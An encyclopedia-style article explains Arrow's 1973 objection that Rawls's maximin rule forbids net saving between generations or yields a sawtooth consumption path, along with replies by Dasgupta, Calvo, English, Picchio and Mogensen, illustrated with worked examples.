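# Arrow's objection to applying Rawls's maximin rule to saving between generations

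## Saving between generations and Rawls's first answer

Arrow's objection to applying maximin to saving is an argument in political philosophy and welfare economics about what each generation owes to later ones. The American economist Kenneth Arrow made it in 1973, in response to the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Maximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off party is, and Rawls had defended a principle of that form for judging inequalities among people who live at the same time. Arrow applied the rule to generations. If each generation cares only for itself, the rule forbids net saving. If each also cares about its children's consumption, a generation may save, but the next one consumes what its parents added, and capital returns to its starting level.

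Since Frank Ramsey's 1928 work, economists had treated the right rate of saving as a problem of maximising welfare over time. In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen reads Rawls as largely responding to that tradition. According to a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* (2021), Rawls's treatment of saving gave rise to the field now called intergenerational justice.

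### A transfer that runs one way

A generation saves by consuming less than it produces and investing the difference in capital. Its net saving is what it adds to the capital it inherited, after replacing what wears out, and is negative if it runs that capital down. Rawls counts knowledge, culture and skills as capital, along with factories and machines, so a society that pays for schools is saving in his sense.

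The people who save bear the cost, while the benefit goes to later people who cannot pay them back. As Rawls put it, "We can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us." Grown children can support their living parents, but nobody can send anything to the dead. In *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, Brandstedt (2016) therefore says that the common idea of justice as reciprocity seems not to apply between generations that do not overlap.

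Rawls cites two earlier writers who found this troubling. The Russian writer Alexander Herzen remarked that people who live later profit from their predecessors' labour without making the same sacrifice, and Immanuel Kant thought it disconcerting that only the last generation should live in the building on which all the others had worked. Rawls considered these feelings natural but misplaced. Nobody can change the direction of time, and in his view questions of justice arise only about how institutions deal with such facts.

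For maximin, though, the direction matters a great deal. A government can tax the rich to help the worst-off among their contemporaries, but if the worst-off are an early, poor generation, no later government can pay them anything. That generation's living standard depends on its own consumption, which falls by whatever it saves.

### The original position and maximin

Rawls asks which principles people would agree to if they did not know how the principles would affect them. He calls this imagined choice the original position. The parties do not know their class, talents, aims, attitude to risk or which generation they belong to, but they do know the general facts of economics and psychology. Each wants as large a share as possible of what Rawls calls primary social goods (liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and the bases of self-respect), and none is concerned with the others' interests.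 Since nothing they know distinguishes one party from another, an argument that convinces one convinces all, and Rawls can treat the agreement as the choice of a single person picked at random.

Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second covers social and economic inequalities, and its best-known part, the difference principle, requires that inequalities among contemporaries most benefit the least advantaged. For example, an entrepreneur may have better prospects than an unskilled worker only if narrowing the gap would make the worker even worse off.

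Suppose a society can choose among four distributions of income between two people. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) uses the figures in the first three, but for groups. In the fourth distribution, one person becomes very rich at the other's expense.

| Distribution | First person | Second person | Income of the worse off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
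| B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| D | 2 | 20 | 2 | 22 |

Under maximin only the smaller income in each row counts, so C comes first, then B, then A, and D last. Adding up the incomes would put D first. C ranks above A despite being far more unequal, because the poorer person has 5 instead of 3, so maximin does not aim at equality as such. Raising the richer person's income in C from 12 to 100 would not change the ranking, because gains to the richer person alone make no difference. Rawls mentions a refined version that would break such ties in favour of the next-worst-off, but he uses the simple one throughout. Picchio points out that in later work Rawls denied that a society must keep growing richer so as to move from A to B or from B to C. He required only that whatever inequalities it has also benefit the worse off.

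The name "maximin" comes from the theory of decisions under uncertainty, where it means choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. In Rawls's example, one option could lose a person $700, another could lose $800, and a third would gain at least $500. Maximin selects the third, although its best result is $800 and one of the others could bring $1,400. Rawls did not think this rule sensible for ordinary life. He thought it suited a choice in which the chooser has no usable probabilities, cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. He argued that the original position has all these features to a very high degree. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) called the difference principle itself the maximin principle, which conflates the rule for distribution with the rule for decisions.

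### The just savings principle of 1971

The difference principle needs a rule for saving before it can settle how much a society should do for its poor today. Rawls observed that a government funding a minimum income from a proportional tax can keep raising both until either the tax damages the economy so much that the poor themselves lose, or too little remains for saving. Applying the second limit requires knowing how much saving is enough. In sections 44 to 46 of the book, Rawls addresses this with a separate just savings principle for what each generation owes to later ones.

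The parties choose a schedule of saving rates by asking how much they would be willing to save at each level of wealth, assuming that every other generation saves at the same rates. To find the rate for a given stage, they imagine themselves as fathers and weigh what they would put aside for their sons against what they would feel entitled to claim from their own fathers. Rawls gave no figures and doubted that anyone could yet define precise limits, but he described how the rates change. A poor society saves at a low rate because saving is hard for it, and a richer one saves more. Once just institutions are firmly in place, the net saving that justice requires falls to zero.

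Picchio, following Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries, calls the two stages an accumulation phase and a steady-state phase. During accumulation, each generation must add to capital. In the steady state, it need only maintain the material base of its institutions. Rawls insisted that a society need not be rich to reach this stage. The purpose of saving is to make just institutions and the fair value of liberty possible, and he suspected that great wealth beyond that would be a hindrance. Citizens may save more for some grand project, but they do not owe it to anyone.

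This sets Rawls apart from the utilitarians, whose principle can require poor generations to save very heavily for the sake of rich ones if it gives future welfare full weight. He wanted to avoid that result without using pure time preference, which gives a person's welfare less weight only because it comes later. He argued that the parties in the original position have no reason to favour one date over another.

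The principle therefore limits what a generation must give up, as well as setting a minimum. In section 46 Rawls discusses the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that the great build-up of capital before the First World War could never have happened in a society that divided its wealth equally. The new rich of the nineteenth century preferred investing to spending, and the general standard of living rose as a result. Rawls held that to defend such inequality, one would have to show that any other arrangement would have left the workers of the time even worse off, and that the greater welfare of their descendants does not excuse their hardship.

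In Rawls's final statement of his theory, the difference principle applies only so far as is "consistent with the just savings principle". A society first sets aside the savings it owes, then uses the rest to make its least advantaged members as well off as it can. Rawls adds that the savings rate is the one the least advantaged of each generation would settle on. They need not invest anything themselves, but they contribute by accepting policies that limit their own consumption for the benefit of the poor of later generations.

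### Present time of entry and ties of sentiment

All of this assumes that the parties have some reason to save, but Rawls saw that on his own assumptions they might have none. He stipulated that the parties all belong to the same generation, though they do not know which, and called this the present time of entry interpretation. The parties know that they are contemporaries and that nothing they decide can change whether earlier generations saved.

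For example, a generation might have 10 units to consume if its predecessors saved and 6 if they did not, and saving for its successors might use 2 units. By saving nothing, it consumes 10 units rather than 8 if its predecessors saved, and 6 rather than 4 if they did not, so saving nothing is better for it in both cases. Mogensen calls this a dominance argument, because one option is better whatever the unknown facts are. The argument doesn't rely on probabilities or aversion to risk, so it applies to a gambler as much as to a cautious person.

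Rawls's veil of ignorance normally stops the parties from tailoring principles to their own advantage, because they don't know enough about themselves to tell what that advantage is. Rawls acknowledged that the veil fails to do this for saving. All the parties belong to the same generation, so a principle that nobody has to save for later generations benefits them all, whichever generation they belong to.

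Rawls could have avoided this difficulty by including representatives of all generations in the original position. He wrote that the veil of ignorance would then be enough, without any change to the parties' motives. He rejected the idea because imagining a gathering of everyone who will ever live would "stretch fantasy too far", and because he wanted a point of view that anybody could take up at any time. Mogensen offers a reason that Rawls did not give. How much people save affects who comes to exist later, so some members of such an assembly might exist only because of the decision they were there to make.

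Rawls therefore kept the present time of entry assumption and changed the parties' motives. The parties now represent family lines in which each generation cares about the next. We can think of them as heads of families whose goodwill extends over at least two generations. Each party cares about someone in the next generation, and everyone in the next generation has someone in the present one who cares about them. Nobody needs to care about remote descendants, because each generation will look after the one that follows. Even the first generation, which inherits no savings, has a reason to save.

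Rawls could have given the parties a duty to their descendants instead of affection for them. He declined because the theory is meant to derive duties from the parties' agreement, so assuming one at the start would beg the question. Assuming affection may be no better, since Rawls says in the same discussion that a conception of justice should not presuppose "extensive ties of natural sentiment", and the parties are indifferent to one another in the rest of the argument. He seems to have thought the exception small, and described it as natural enough. Arrow asked why the theory should include family feeling but exclude national or tribal feeling. Rawls later replaced the assumption of affection with a different condition on the choice of a savings principle.

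### Rawls's concession about maximin

Like present time of entry, maximin is an obstacle to saving, and it would remain one even if every generation were represented in the original position. In an example from Picchio, every generation has an income of 2 if nobody saves. If all follow a savings schedule, the first generation has 1, the second 3, and the third and all later ones 5. The lowest income is 2 without saving and 1 with it. Maximin therefore favours no saving, although saving would make every later generation better off, most of them by a wide margin.

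Rawls had seen this by 1971. On page 291 of the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he calls the difference principle inapplicable to saving and adds that it would "seem to imply, if anything, that there be no saving at all". His reason is that later generations cannot improve the situation of the least fortunate first generation. The revised edition (1999, pages 253 and 254) adds a second possibility. It says the principle entails either no saving or too little for a society to reach the conditions in which everyone can effectively exercise the equal liberties. According to Times Higher Education's *The first principle of justice* (2000), the revised text dates from 1975, when it came out in German, so the addition reached print after Arrow's criticism.

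Because of this concession, Arrow's objection has to show more than that self-interested generations save nothing under maximin, which Rawls had already granted. Arrow took Rawls to hold that maximin, "properly interpreted", can determine a just rate of saving, but Rawls had called the difference principle inapplicable to the problem. Rawls's defence is his amendment, a separate savings principle chosen by parties who care about their children. But he gave no exact rule for how these parties weigh their own consumption against their children's, only the picture of fathers and sons. He had recommended maximin to the same parties for their main choice, and if they also use it for saving, the objection applies to the amended theory as well as the simple one. Arrow addressed that case directly by counting the children's consumption as part of each generation's welfare and applying maximin again.

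## Arrow's argument that maximin leaves capital where it began

Arrow published two papers on Rawls in 1973, with different arguments about saving. In a few paragraphs of the review already mentioned, in the *Journal of Philosophy*, he argues in words that maximin leads to a saving rate of zero, and then objects to ties of sentiment as a way out. In the second paper, *Rawls's Principle of Just Saving*, reprinted in his collection *Social Choice and Justice* (1983), he assumes the ties of sentiment and works out mathematically what maximin then requires.

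### Zero saving and its variants

In the review, Arrow reads Rawls's parties as agreeing that each generation will leave a fixed fraction of its income to the next and receive the same fraction of the previous generation's income. Arrow first asks why they would choose a fixed fraction when they could let it rise with wealth. This objection does little to weaken Rawls's position, because his schedule of saving rates already varies with wealth.

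His second difficulty applies to any schedule, and Rawls had largely conceded it. The first generation loses by any saving, so under maximin the agreed rate is zero. Maximin also rules out running capital down, since that would make some later generation the worst off. Simmons (1975) points out this symmetry in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* and quotes the verdict that an economy that starts in poverty "is doomed to poverty".

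HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* says the economist Jan Tinbergen had already alluded to this result in 1960. The result depends on generations not overlapping. HET Website notes that Edmund Phelps and John Riley later studied a case in which people who save when young get part of the benefit back when they are old, so net saving need not be zero.

Arrow considered two changes to the assumptions. The first is that technology improves, which makes later generations better off even if nobody saves. The earliest generations are then the worst off, and maximin favours helping them in the only way possible, by letting them consume some of the capital they inherited. Net saving becomes negative, to the extent that a society can physically run down its capital.

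Population growth works the other way. If the population grows while capital stays the same, each person has less capital to work with and income per head falls. Later generations become the worst off, so maximin requires enough saving to keep capital per head constant. Without technical progress, the required share of income is

saving rate = population growth rate × capital–output ratio.

For example, suppose the population grows by 1% a year and capital is worth three years' income. To keep capital per person constant, society must increase its capital by 1% a year, which means saving 3% of each year's income. Total capital rises, but a society following this rule never becomes richer per head than the first generation was.

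### Arrow's doubts about ties of sentiment

Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. Arrow guessed that any justification for providing for the future would "run somewhat along these lines", but he thought this assumption was a major departure from the self-interest that Rawls had assumed until then. He also observed that it works much like discounting, because later welfare counts for less if fathers care more about themselves than about their sons, or more about their sons than about later descendants.

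Arrow asked why the theory should leave out envy and national or tribal feeling. Earlier in the review he had explained that if the theory admitted such feelings, the parties might disagree about how much benevolence or malevolence to have, and Rawls could no longer assume that they all reach the same conclusion. A party with strong family feeling would then want a higher saving rate than a party with little.

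Arrow also thought a theory of justice ought to examine the family along with other institutions. Rawls built the family into his description of the parties, so they never get to question its role.

His last criticism concerned who should pay for saving. If people save only because they care about their own children, parents should presumably bear the burden, perhaps in proportion to the number of their children. Childless people should then pay no taxes for schools and public construction, which are forms of saving. Arrow thought that parties moved only by family ties would agree to this. Rawls can partly answer the criticism, because he stipulated that every party cares about somebody in the next generation, who need not be the party's own child. But this answer weakens his description of the parties as heads of families, which made the affection seem natural.

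### The sawtooth path

Unlike these criticisms, Arrow's second paper shows what maximin would require if Rawls were allowed his assumption. Suga and Udagawa (2007) restate Arrow's model and main theorem in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*.

The economy has a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital. Each generation consists of one representative person, generations do not overlap, and the series never ends. Generation *t* starts with capital *k(t)* and consumes *c(t)*. Every unit it leaves in production becomes γ units for the next generation, where γ is greater than 1:

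*k(t+1) = γ(k(t) − c(t))*.

If γ is 1.5 and the first generation starts with 100 units, it can consume 33.3 and leave 66.7, which grow back to 100. Every later generation can do the same. When each generation cares only about its own consumption, this constant path is the maximin path, as in the review.

Now suppose that parents also care about their children's consumption. The welfare of generation *t* is

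*W(t) = U(c(t)) + βU(c(t+1))*.

Here *U* measures the satisfaction from consumption, and each extra unit of consumption adds less satisfaction than the one before. The number β, which is at most 1, is the weight parents give to their children's satisfaction relative to their own.

Whether maximin now allows saving depends on the product βγ. If a parent and child consume the same amount and the parent gives up a small unit of consumption, the child receives γ units, and the parent values each of them β times as much as a unit of their own. The parent gains only if βγ is greater than 1. If βγ is 1 or less, saving doesn't help the first generation, and running capital down would hurt a later one, so maximin still requires constant consumption.

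If βγ is greater than 1, the first generation does save. Let β be 0.8, so that βγ is 1.2, and let *U* be the natural logarithm of consumption. The maximin path is then as follows.

| Generation | Capital inherited | Consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (*t* = 0) | 100 | 30.9 | 6.319 |
| Second (*t* = 1) | 103.7 | 37.0 | 6.356 |
| Third (*t* = 2) | 100 | 30.9 | 6.319 |
| Fourth (*t* = 3) | 103.7 | 37.0 | 6.356 |

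The first generation consumes about 2.5 units less than on the constant path, and these grow into 3.7 extra units for the second. The second consumes all of them, so the third inherits 100 and the cycle begins again. Consumption follows a sawtooth path. Every generation, including those that save, is slightly better off than on the constant path, where everyone's welfare would be 6.312. But capital is no higher after a hundred generations than at the start.

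Arrow's theorem covers parents who care about any fixed number of generations. When they care about more generations, the cycle is longer, but capital still returns to its starting level. If parents in the example also care about their grandchildren, with a weight of 0.64, consumption is 28.8, 34.6 and 41.5 over three generations and then drops back to 28.8. Capital rises from 100 to 106.7 and then 108.2, and the third generation returns it to 100.

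### Why no other path does better

Under maximin, the second generation shouldn't save any of its 3.7 extra units for the third, because the first generation cares about the second's consumption but not about any later generation's. Whatever the second passes on is a loss to the first, which is already among the worst off.

The proof extends this reasoning to the whole series. A unit of capital left alone for *t* generations becomes γ^t units, so a unit of consumption in generation *t* costs γ^(−t) units of the original capital. A path is possible only if the total cost of its consumption is no more than *k(0)*. Now take the even-numbered generations, weight their welfare by the same factors, and add it up:

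*W(0) + γ^(−2)W(2) + γ^(−4)W(4) + …*

Each generation's consumption enters this sum exactly once. *W(0)* covers generations 0 and 1, *W(2)* covers generations 2 and 3, and so on. To make the sum as large as possible, a planner should spend the original capital so that its last unit adds equally to the sum wherever it goes. This gives every even-numbered generation the same consumption and every odd-numbered generation the same, higher consumption, with

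*U′(c even) = βγU′(c odd)*,

where *U′* is the satisfaction from one more unit. With logarithms, the odd-numbered generations consume βγ, or 1.2, times as much as the even-numbered ones, which is the ratio of 37.0 to 30.9.

The sawtooth therefore gives the largest sum the economy can produce. A path that made every even-numbered generation better off would give a larger sum, so no such path exists. On any other path, at least one of these generations gets no more than 6.319. Since the even-numbered generations are the worst off on the sawtooth, no other path has a higher minimum.

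In a passage that HET Website quotes, Arrow called it "at least questionable" that the sawtooth corresponds to "any intuitive idea of justice". Two generations with the same tastes and technology consume different amounts only because one is odd-numbered in the series and the other even-numbered.

Suga and Udagawa show, however, that the sawtooth follows from principles that egalitarians might accept. Hammond equity, a common egalitarian principle, favours a change that helps a worse-off party at the expense of a better-off one, provided the second stays at least as well off as the first. It compares situations that differ for only two parties. In Arrow's model, changing one generation's consumption also changes its parents' welfare, so Suga and Udagawa restate the principle for groups of successive generations. They prove that if a ranking of paths satisfies this group version, ranks one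 path above another whenever it is better for everyone, and always has a best path, then that best path is the sawtooth. The group principle gives priority to the worst off, so the proof won't persuade anyone who doubts that priority. But an egalitarian who dislikes the sawtooth must give up one of these conditions or measure welfare differently.

### The second generation's reason to change the plan

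The sawtooth is the best plan under maximin when the first generation chooses. Suppose the second generation, with its 103.7 units, applies maximin again to only itself and its successors. It faces the first generation's problem with slightly more capital, so it should consume the same proportion of it, 30.9%. It would consume 32.0 units instead of 37.0 and plan 38.4 for the third generation. Its welfare would still rise from 6.356 to 6.385, because it cares about its children too. This is time inconsistency, since a later generation applying the same rule rejects the earlier plan.

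The change hurts the first generation, which saved so that its children could consume 37.0. Its welfare falls from 6.319 to 6.202, lower than the 6.312 it would have had on the constant path.

If every generation reconsidered in this way, each would save, and capital would grow by 3.7% a generation. Arrow's conclusion that capital returns to its starting level therefore holds if later generations keep to the original plan. The second generation would have a reason to keep to it if it counted the first generation's welfare, because consuming less than 37.0 lowers the welfare of the worst off. Maximin's recommendation changes only when it leaves out people who are already dead, so the question is whether the second generation owes it to them to consume as much as they hoped it would.

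The model's technology is also very simple, since output is always proportional to the capital in use. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, dropped that assumption and found that later generations may or may not follow the best plan. This finding partly overturned an earlier result.

### Dasgupta's equilibrium saving

The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed an alternative in 1974 that avoids time inconsistency by giving up the single plan. In Simmons's account, each generation chooses the saving ratio that is best for itself, taking its successor's ratio as given and knowing that whatever it saves will raise its successor's income. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no generation would do better by changing its own choice, so none wants to depart from it when its turn comes. Simmons considered this close to Rawls's own method, in which the parties ask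 what they would save if others saved at the same rates.

In the example, the best ratio is β/(1 + β), or 44%, whatever the successor does. The first generation consumes 55.6 of its 100 units and leaves 44.4, which grow to only 66.7. The second consumes 37.0 and leaves still less. Capital falls by a third every generation, so parental affection of this strength does not protect remote descendants. Capital would keep its level only if γ were 2.25 instead of 1.5.

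Simmons adds that the equilibrium may not be Pareto efficient, meaning that some people could gain without anybody losing, and the one in the example is not. Suppose the first generation consumed 50 instead of 55.6 and the second consumed all the extra output, raising its consumption from 37.0 to 45.4. The third would inherit the same amount as before. The first generation's welfare would rise from 6.907 to 6.964, and the second would also be better off. Smaller trades of the same kind between the third and fourth generations, the fifth and sixth, and so on could make every generation better off.

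They do not make this trade because the first generation can't control what the second does. The second would save 44% of anything extra for the third, and the first doesn't care about the third. Bernheim and Ray (1987), in *Economic Growth with Intergenerational Altruism*, found that under certain natural conditions, equilibria of this kind are never Pareto optimal in the traditional sense, although they are optimal in a modified one.

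### Calvo's reply

In 1978 the economist Guillermo Calvo objected to how Arrow and Dasgupta had described affection. Their parents care about what their children consume but ignore their children's concern for the grandchildren. A parent of this kind would rather see a child spend an inheritance than pass some of it on, even if the child would be happier passing it on. In Calvo's version, which HET Website sets out, parents value their children's whole welfare:

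*W(t) = U(c(t)) + βW(t+1)*.

The children's welfare includes the grandchildren's, and so on without end. Replacing each *W* in turn gives

*W(0) = U(c(0)) + βU(c(1)) + β²U(c(2)) + …*

The first generation now cares about all its descendants, with a weight that shrinks by a fifth at each generation if β is 0.8. In the example, the best path for the first generation has every generation consume 20% of its capital. The first consumes 20 units and leaves 80, which grow to 120. The second consumes 24 and leaves 96, which grow to 144. Consumption and capital both rise by 20% a generation, so each generation has higher welfare than the one before. Because the first is the worst off, the best path for it is also the maximin path. When the second generation solves the problem again, its best choice is to consume 20% of 120, which is the 24 units already in the plan.

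The different assumptions lead the same economy to very different places.

| Path | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Capital left to the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cares only for itself, maximin | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Arrow's sawtooth | 30.9 | 37.0 | 30.9 | 37.0 | 100 |
| Each applies Arrow's rule afresh | 30.9 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 34.4 | 115.7 |
| Dasgupta's equilibrium | 55.6 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 16.5 | 19.8 |
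| Calvo's version, maximin | 20.0 | 24.0 | 28.8 | 34.6 | 207.4 |

Calvo showed that the sawtooth depends on a particular kind of affection, and that maximin can allow lasting growth. But if β were 0.6, βγ would be 0.9, and the path best for the first generation would shrink capital by 10% a generation. Later generations would then be the worst off, and maximin would again require constant consumption and no net saving. Asheim (1988), in *Rawlsian Intergenerational Justice as a Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in a Resource Technology*, combined Calvo's kind of affection with a resource that people can use up, and found that the maximin plan is still time-inconsistent for some starting conditions.

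When the reply works, it brings maximin close to the view Rawls was trying to avoid. The first generation maximises the same sum as a utilitarian who gives each generation's satisfaction β times the weight of the previous generation's. Rawls rejected pure time preference. He could say that β measures a parent's affection and has nothing to do with dates, but the recommended saving is the same, as Arrow had suggested in his review. The first generation also has to save heavily. It is the poorest on this path, yet it consumes 20 units when it could have had 33.3, and consumption does not pass 33.3 until the fourth generation. Maximin permits this only because it counts the first generation's concern for its descendants as part of that generation's own welfare.

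## Rawls's revised principle and its defenders

In his later work, Rawls stopped assuming that the parties care about their children and instead restricted what they may choose. The parties still all belong to one generation, and they are indifferent to one another's interests, as in the rest of his theory. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), they agree to a savings principle on the condition that "they must want all previous generations to have followed it". In *Political Liberalism* (1993), they must also want later generations to follow it.

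As in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the parties choose a schedule of saving rates, but a party that would like to save nothing must now accept that its ancestors saved nothing either. Since the parties don't know which generation they belong to, the principle they choose applies to all generations.

The new condition made ties of sentiment unnecessary. In a note that Picchio quotes, Rawls called his first solution "defective". He credited the new approach to the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and added that Jane English had reached it independently. Pontin (2019) writes in *The Role of 'Previous Generations' in the Just Savings Principle* that Nagel and Parfit had made their criticism in private conversation. Rawls did not credit Arrow with the revision or present it as a reply to him.

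Even so, Arrow's doubts about family feeling do not apply to the revised principle, because the parties no longer have such feelings. The sawtooth also disappears, since it arises only when parents count their children's consumption as part of their own welfare. That leaves the simpler result that maximin forbids net saving when each generation cares only for itself. Rawls's new condition avoids this result only if the parties use some rule other than maximin to choose their savings principle, and he did not say which rule they use.

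### English's two arguments

English (1977), in *Justice between generations*, objected that by assuming ties of sentiment, Rawls builds in the saving that his theory was supposed to justify. The assumption also doesn't determine the rate of saving, because Rawls never said how much the parties care about their descendants. English offered two arguments for saving that don't depend on affection.

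Her first argument starts from Rawls's assumption of strict compliance. In what he calls ideal theory, he works out his principles for a society in which everybody follows them. English inferred that the parties should expect other generations to follow the savings principle too. In the earlier example, a generation has 10 units if its predecessors saved and 6 if they did not, and saving uses 2. On English's reading, the parties consume 8 if they choose saving, because their predecessors also saved, and 6 if they choose not to save, because their predecessors saved nothing either. Saving is therefore in their own interest. Rawls had treated the predecessors' conduct as independent of the parties' choice, so he compared 8 with 10 and 4 with 6.

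Brandstedt doubts that compliance can give the parties a reason to save. He points out that Rawls had already assumed compliance in 1971, and the parties still had no such reason. He reads the agreement as one between contemporaries, so the conduct of earlier generations does not affect whether it is fair. He therefore considers the later condition a suspicious addition to the theory. Rawls's other conditions on the parties' choice are general, but this one seems to serve only to produce saving. Under it, the parties must also have a particular desire about the past, which standard decision theory does not normally require of a rational person.

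It is also unclear what the parties are supposed to want. Mogensen notes that if they choose the saving schedule they would most like their ancestors to have followed, they may choose a very harsh one, because they do not bear their ancestors' sacrifices. Saving also affects who is born, so the parties might want earlier generations to have done exactly what they did, since otherwise the parties would almost certainly not exist. But that would make any history of saving just.

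The political philosopher Brian Barry made the more basic objection that it is absurd to call our relations with past people just or unjust, because nobody can make them better off. This objection does not seem to apply to the revised principle, which benefits later generations. The parties consider their ancestors only to decide what to do for their successors. Pontin adds that the duty to save does not depend on whether earlier generations really saved. If they squandered what they had, the present generation may have to save more than it otherwise would.

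English's second argument deals with Rawls's concession that the difference principle would forbid saving. In Arrow's model each generation is a single person, so if one generation saves, a worse-off person gives something up for a better-off one. But real generations contain both rich and poor people. Suppose the poor of one generation have 4 units and the rich have 10, and the next generation will have the same if nobody saves. If the rich save 1 unit and this raises the next generation's poor to 5, the savers still have 9, far more than the people they help.

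The lowest income is 4 with or without saving, so simple maximin permits it. The refined version, which English sets out in a note, favours saving because saving raises the second-lowest income from 4 to 5. Saving by the better-off conflicts with the difference principle only if everyone in the earlier generation is worse off than everyone in the later ones.

But the rich could give their unit to the poor of their own time instead, and the difference principle requires helping those people first. English therefore counted only what the rich can save after doing all they can for their poor contemporaries. If that help takes everything the rich can spare, there is no progress. She thought something would usually be left, partly because maintaining machines and recording knowledge costs much less than producing them again.

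Under English's principle the rate of saving would be low, and she accepted that a society starting at subsistence might never have a duty to start saving. Her principle also allows poor early generations to run deficits at the expense of richer later ones, much as Arrow found that maximin favours running down capital when technology improves. Her argument therefore weakens Arrow's result for unequal societies, but maximin still forbids net saving in a society where everyone is equally poor.

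### The generation that begins saving

Both the revised condition and English's first argument depend on what a generation receives from its predecessors, but the first generation to accumulate capital receives nothing. In the example, that generation has 6 units and consumes only 4 if it saves.

| Principle | Consumption of the first generation | Consumption of any later generation |
|---|---|---|
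| Every generation saves | 4 | 8 |
| No generation saves | 6 | 6 |

If the parties knew that they were not the first generation, they would choose saving. Since they do not know this, and under maximin they compare 4 with 6, they choose not to save. Picchio observes that Rawls's old assumption did not have this problem, because affection for the second generation gave even the first a reason to save.

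Daniel Attas calls the problem contrived. He argues that the first generation's loss comes from moving out of an unjust situation in which nobody saves, and that Rawls's principles are for societies that are already just. Picchio replies that in Rawls's account just institutions are not firmly in place until accumulation ends. If the first generation's saving belonged to the transition to a just society, so would the saving of every other generation in the accumulation phase, and the difference principle would apply to none of them.

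Brandstedt tries to give the first generation its own reason to save. He adds a sixth primary good, sustainability of values, to Rawls's list. Many things people care about, such as cancer research, religions and traditions, would lose much of their point if society were about to end. Brandstedt draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that people would lose confidence in many activities if they knew nobody would live after them. The parties don't know which projects they have, but they know most projects need a future, so they have a reason to provide for one. This is a good argument for keeping society going, but it gives less support to making later generations richer, which is the purpose of the first generation's sacrifice.

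### Picchio's maximax defence

Picchio keeps the parties self-interested but changes their decision rule. He argues that they should use maximax, choosing the option whose best possible result is highest. In the table above, they would compare 8 with 6 and choose saving.

Picchio derives this rule from Rawls's own account of when caution makes sense, although it seems odd for Rawls's cautious parties. He accepts that the parties lack usable probabilities, which is one of Rawls's conditions for using maximin. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone, but Picchio answers that they can't do this for generations because they don't know how many there will be. Rawls's other conditions fail, however, because the gains from saving are large and the low rates for poor societies make the first generation's burden bearable. Picchio concludes that maximax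 is reasonable when there are no probabilities, much to gain and nothing intolerable to lose.

He also argues that Rawls can drop maximin here without contradiction. In the *Restatement*, Rawls said that maximin reasoning mainly supports the first principle, which protects the basic liberties. He based the difference principle on other grounds, chiefly reciprocity, and blamed his 1971 exposition for the misunderstanding. Arrow had treated the difference principle and the maximin decision rule as the same, so this clarification removes part of his case. It does not give the parties a reason to save, so Picchio has to supply one.

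But maximax does not lead to the principle Rawls wanted. Picchio extends his earlier example to four principles, using figures that represent each generation's general level of income and wealth.

| Principle | First | Second | Third | Later | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's principle | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Positive saving | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 | more than 5 |
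| Aggressive saving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | highest of all |

Rawls's principle eventually lets net saving stop, but under positive saving every generation adds to capital and growth never ends. A party's best outcome is to belong to a late generation, and positive saving improves that outcome, so the parties prefer positive saving. Picchio acknowledges that Rawls would have rejected this conclusion.

Aggressive saving is a bigger problem. It keeps every generation but the last at the first generation's level so that the last can be extremely rich, and maximax seems to favour it. Picchio replies that the parties cannot consider being the last generation, because they belong to a society that continues from one generation to the next. People can learn that they are the first to save, but they can't normally know that they are the last.

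But a similar schedule is possible even without a last generation. Suppose the first hundred generations all live at level 1. Consumption then grows as it does under positive saving, but from a much larger stock of capital. Every generation after a certain date would be richer than under Picchio's principle, and each early generation would bear a burden he has already called acceptable. Under maximax, the parties have no reason to prefer his gentler schedule.

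Picchio also appeals to indirect reciprocity, in which people repay a benefit by helping someone other than the giver. Under positive saving, every generation after the first receives something from its predecessors and leaves something to its successors. Under Rawls's principle, generations living after accumulation ends receive a great deal and have to add nothing, which Picchio regards as free riding. If the early generations' burden is fair because of this argument, though, maximax alone cannot show that it is fair.

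Maximax therefore has a considerable drawback for a Rawlsian. Rawls insisted that the greater welfare of descendants does not excuse hardship imposed on earlier people, but a party using maximax considers only how well off the luckiest generation will be. Only the requirement that no outcome be intolerable protects the first generation. Picchio stipulates that this generation's burden is light enough to meet the requirement, although in his illustrative figures it gives up half its income.

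### Mogensen's evidential reading

Mogensen addresses a different weakness, the conflict between English's first argument and Rawls's original dominance argument. He thinks each is sound under a different theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act expected to cause the best result, while evidential decision theory recommends the act a person would be happiest to learn they will choose.

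The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal theorists take both boxes because the million is already either in the closed box or not, while evidential theorists take only the closed box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

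The parties can't cause their ancestors to have saved, so under causal decision theory they save nothing, as Rawls rightly said in 1971. But if all generations comply with the same principle, whether the parties save is evidence of whether their ancestors saved. Under evidential decision theory, the parties count that evidence as a reason to save and weigh it against the cost of saving. This gives a definite meaning to Rawls's phrase about wanting earlier generations to have followed the principle. Evidential decision theory also solves the problem about who is born, because the parties already know that they exist, and nothing they learn about past saving can change that.

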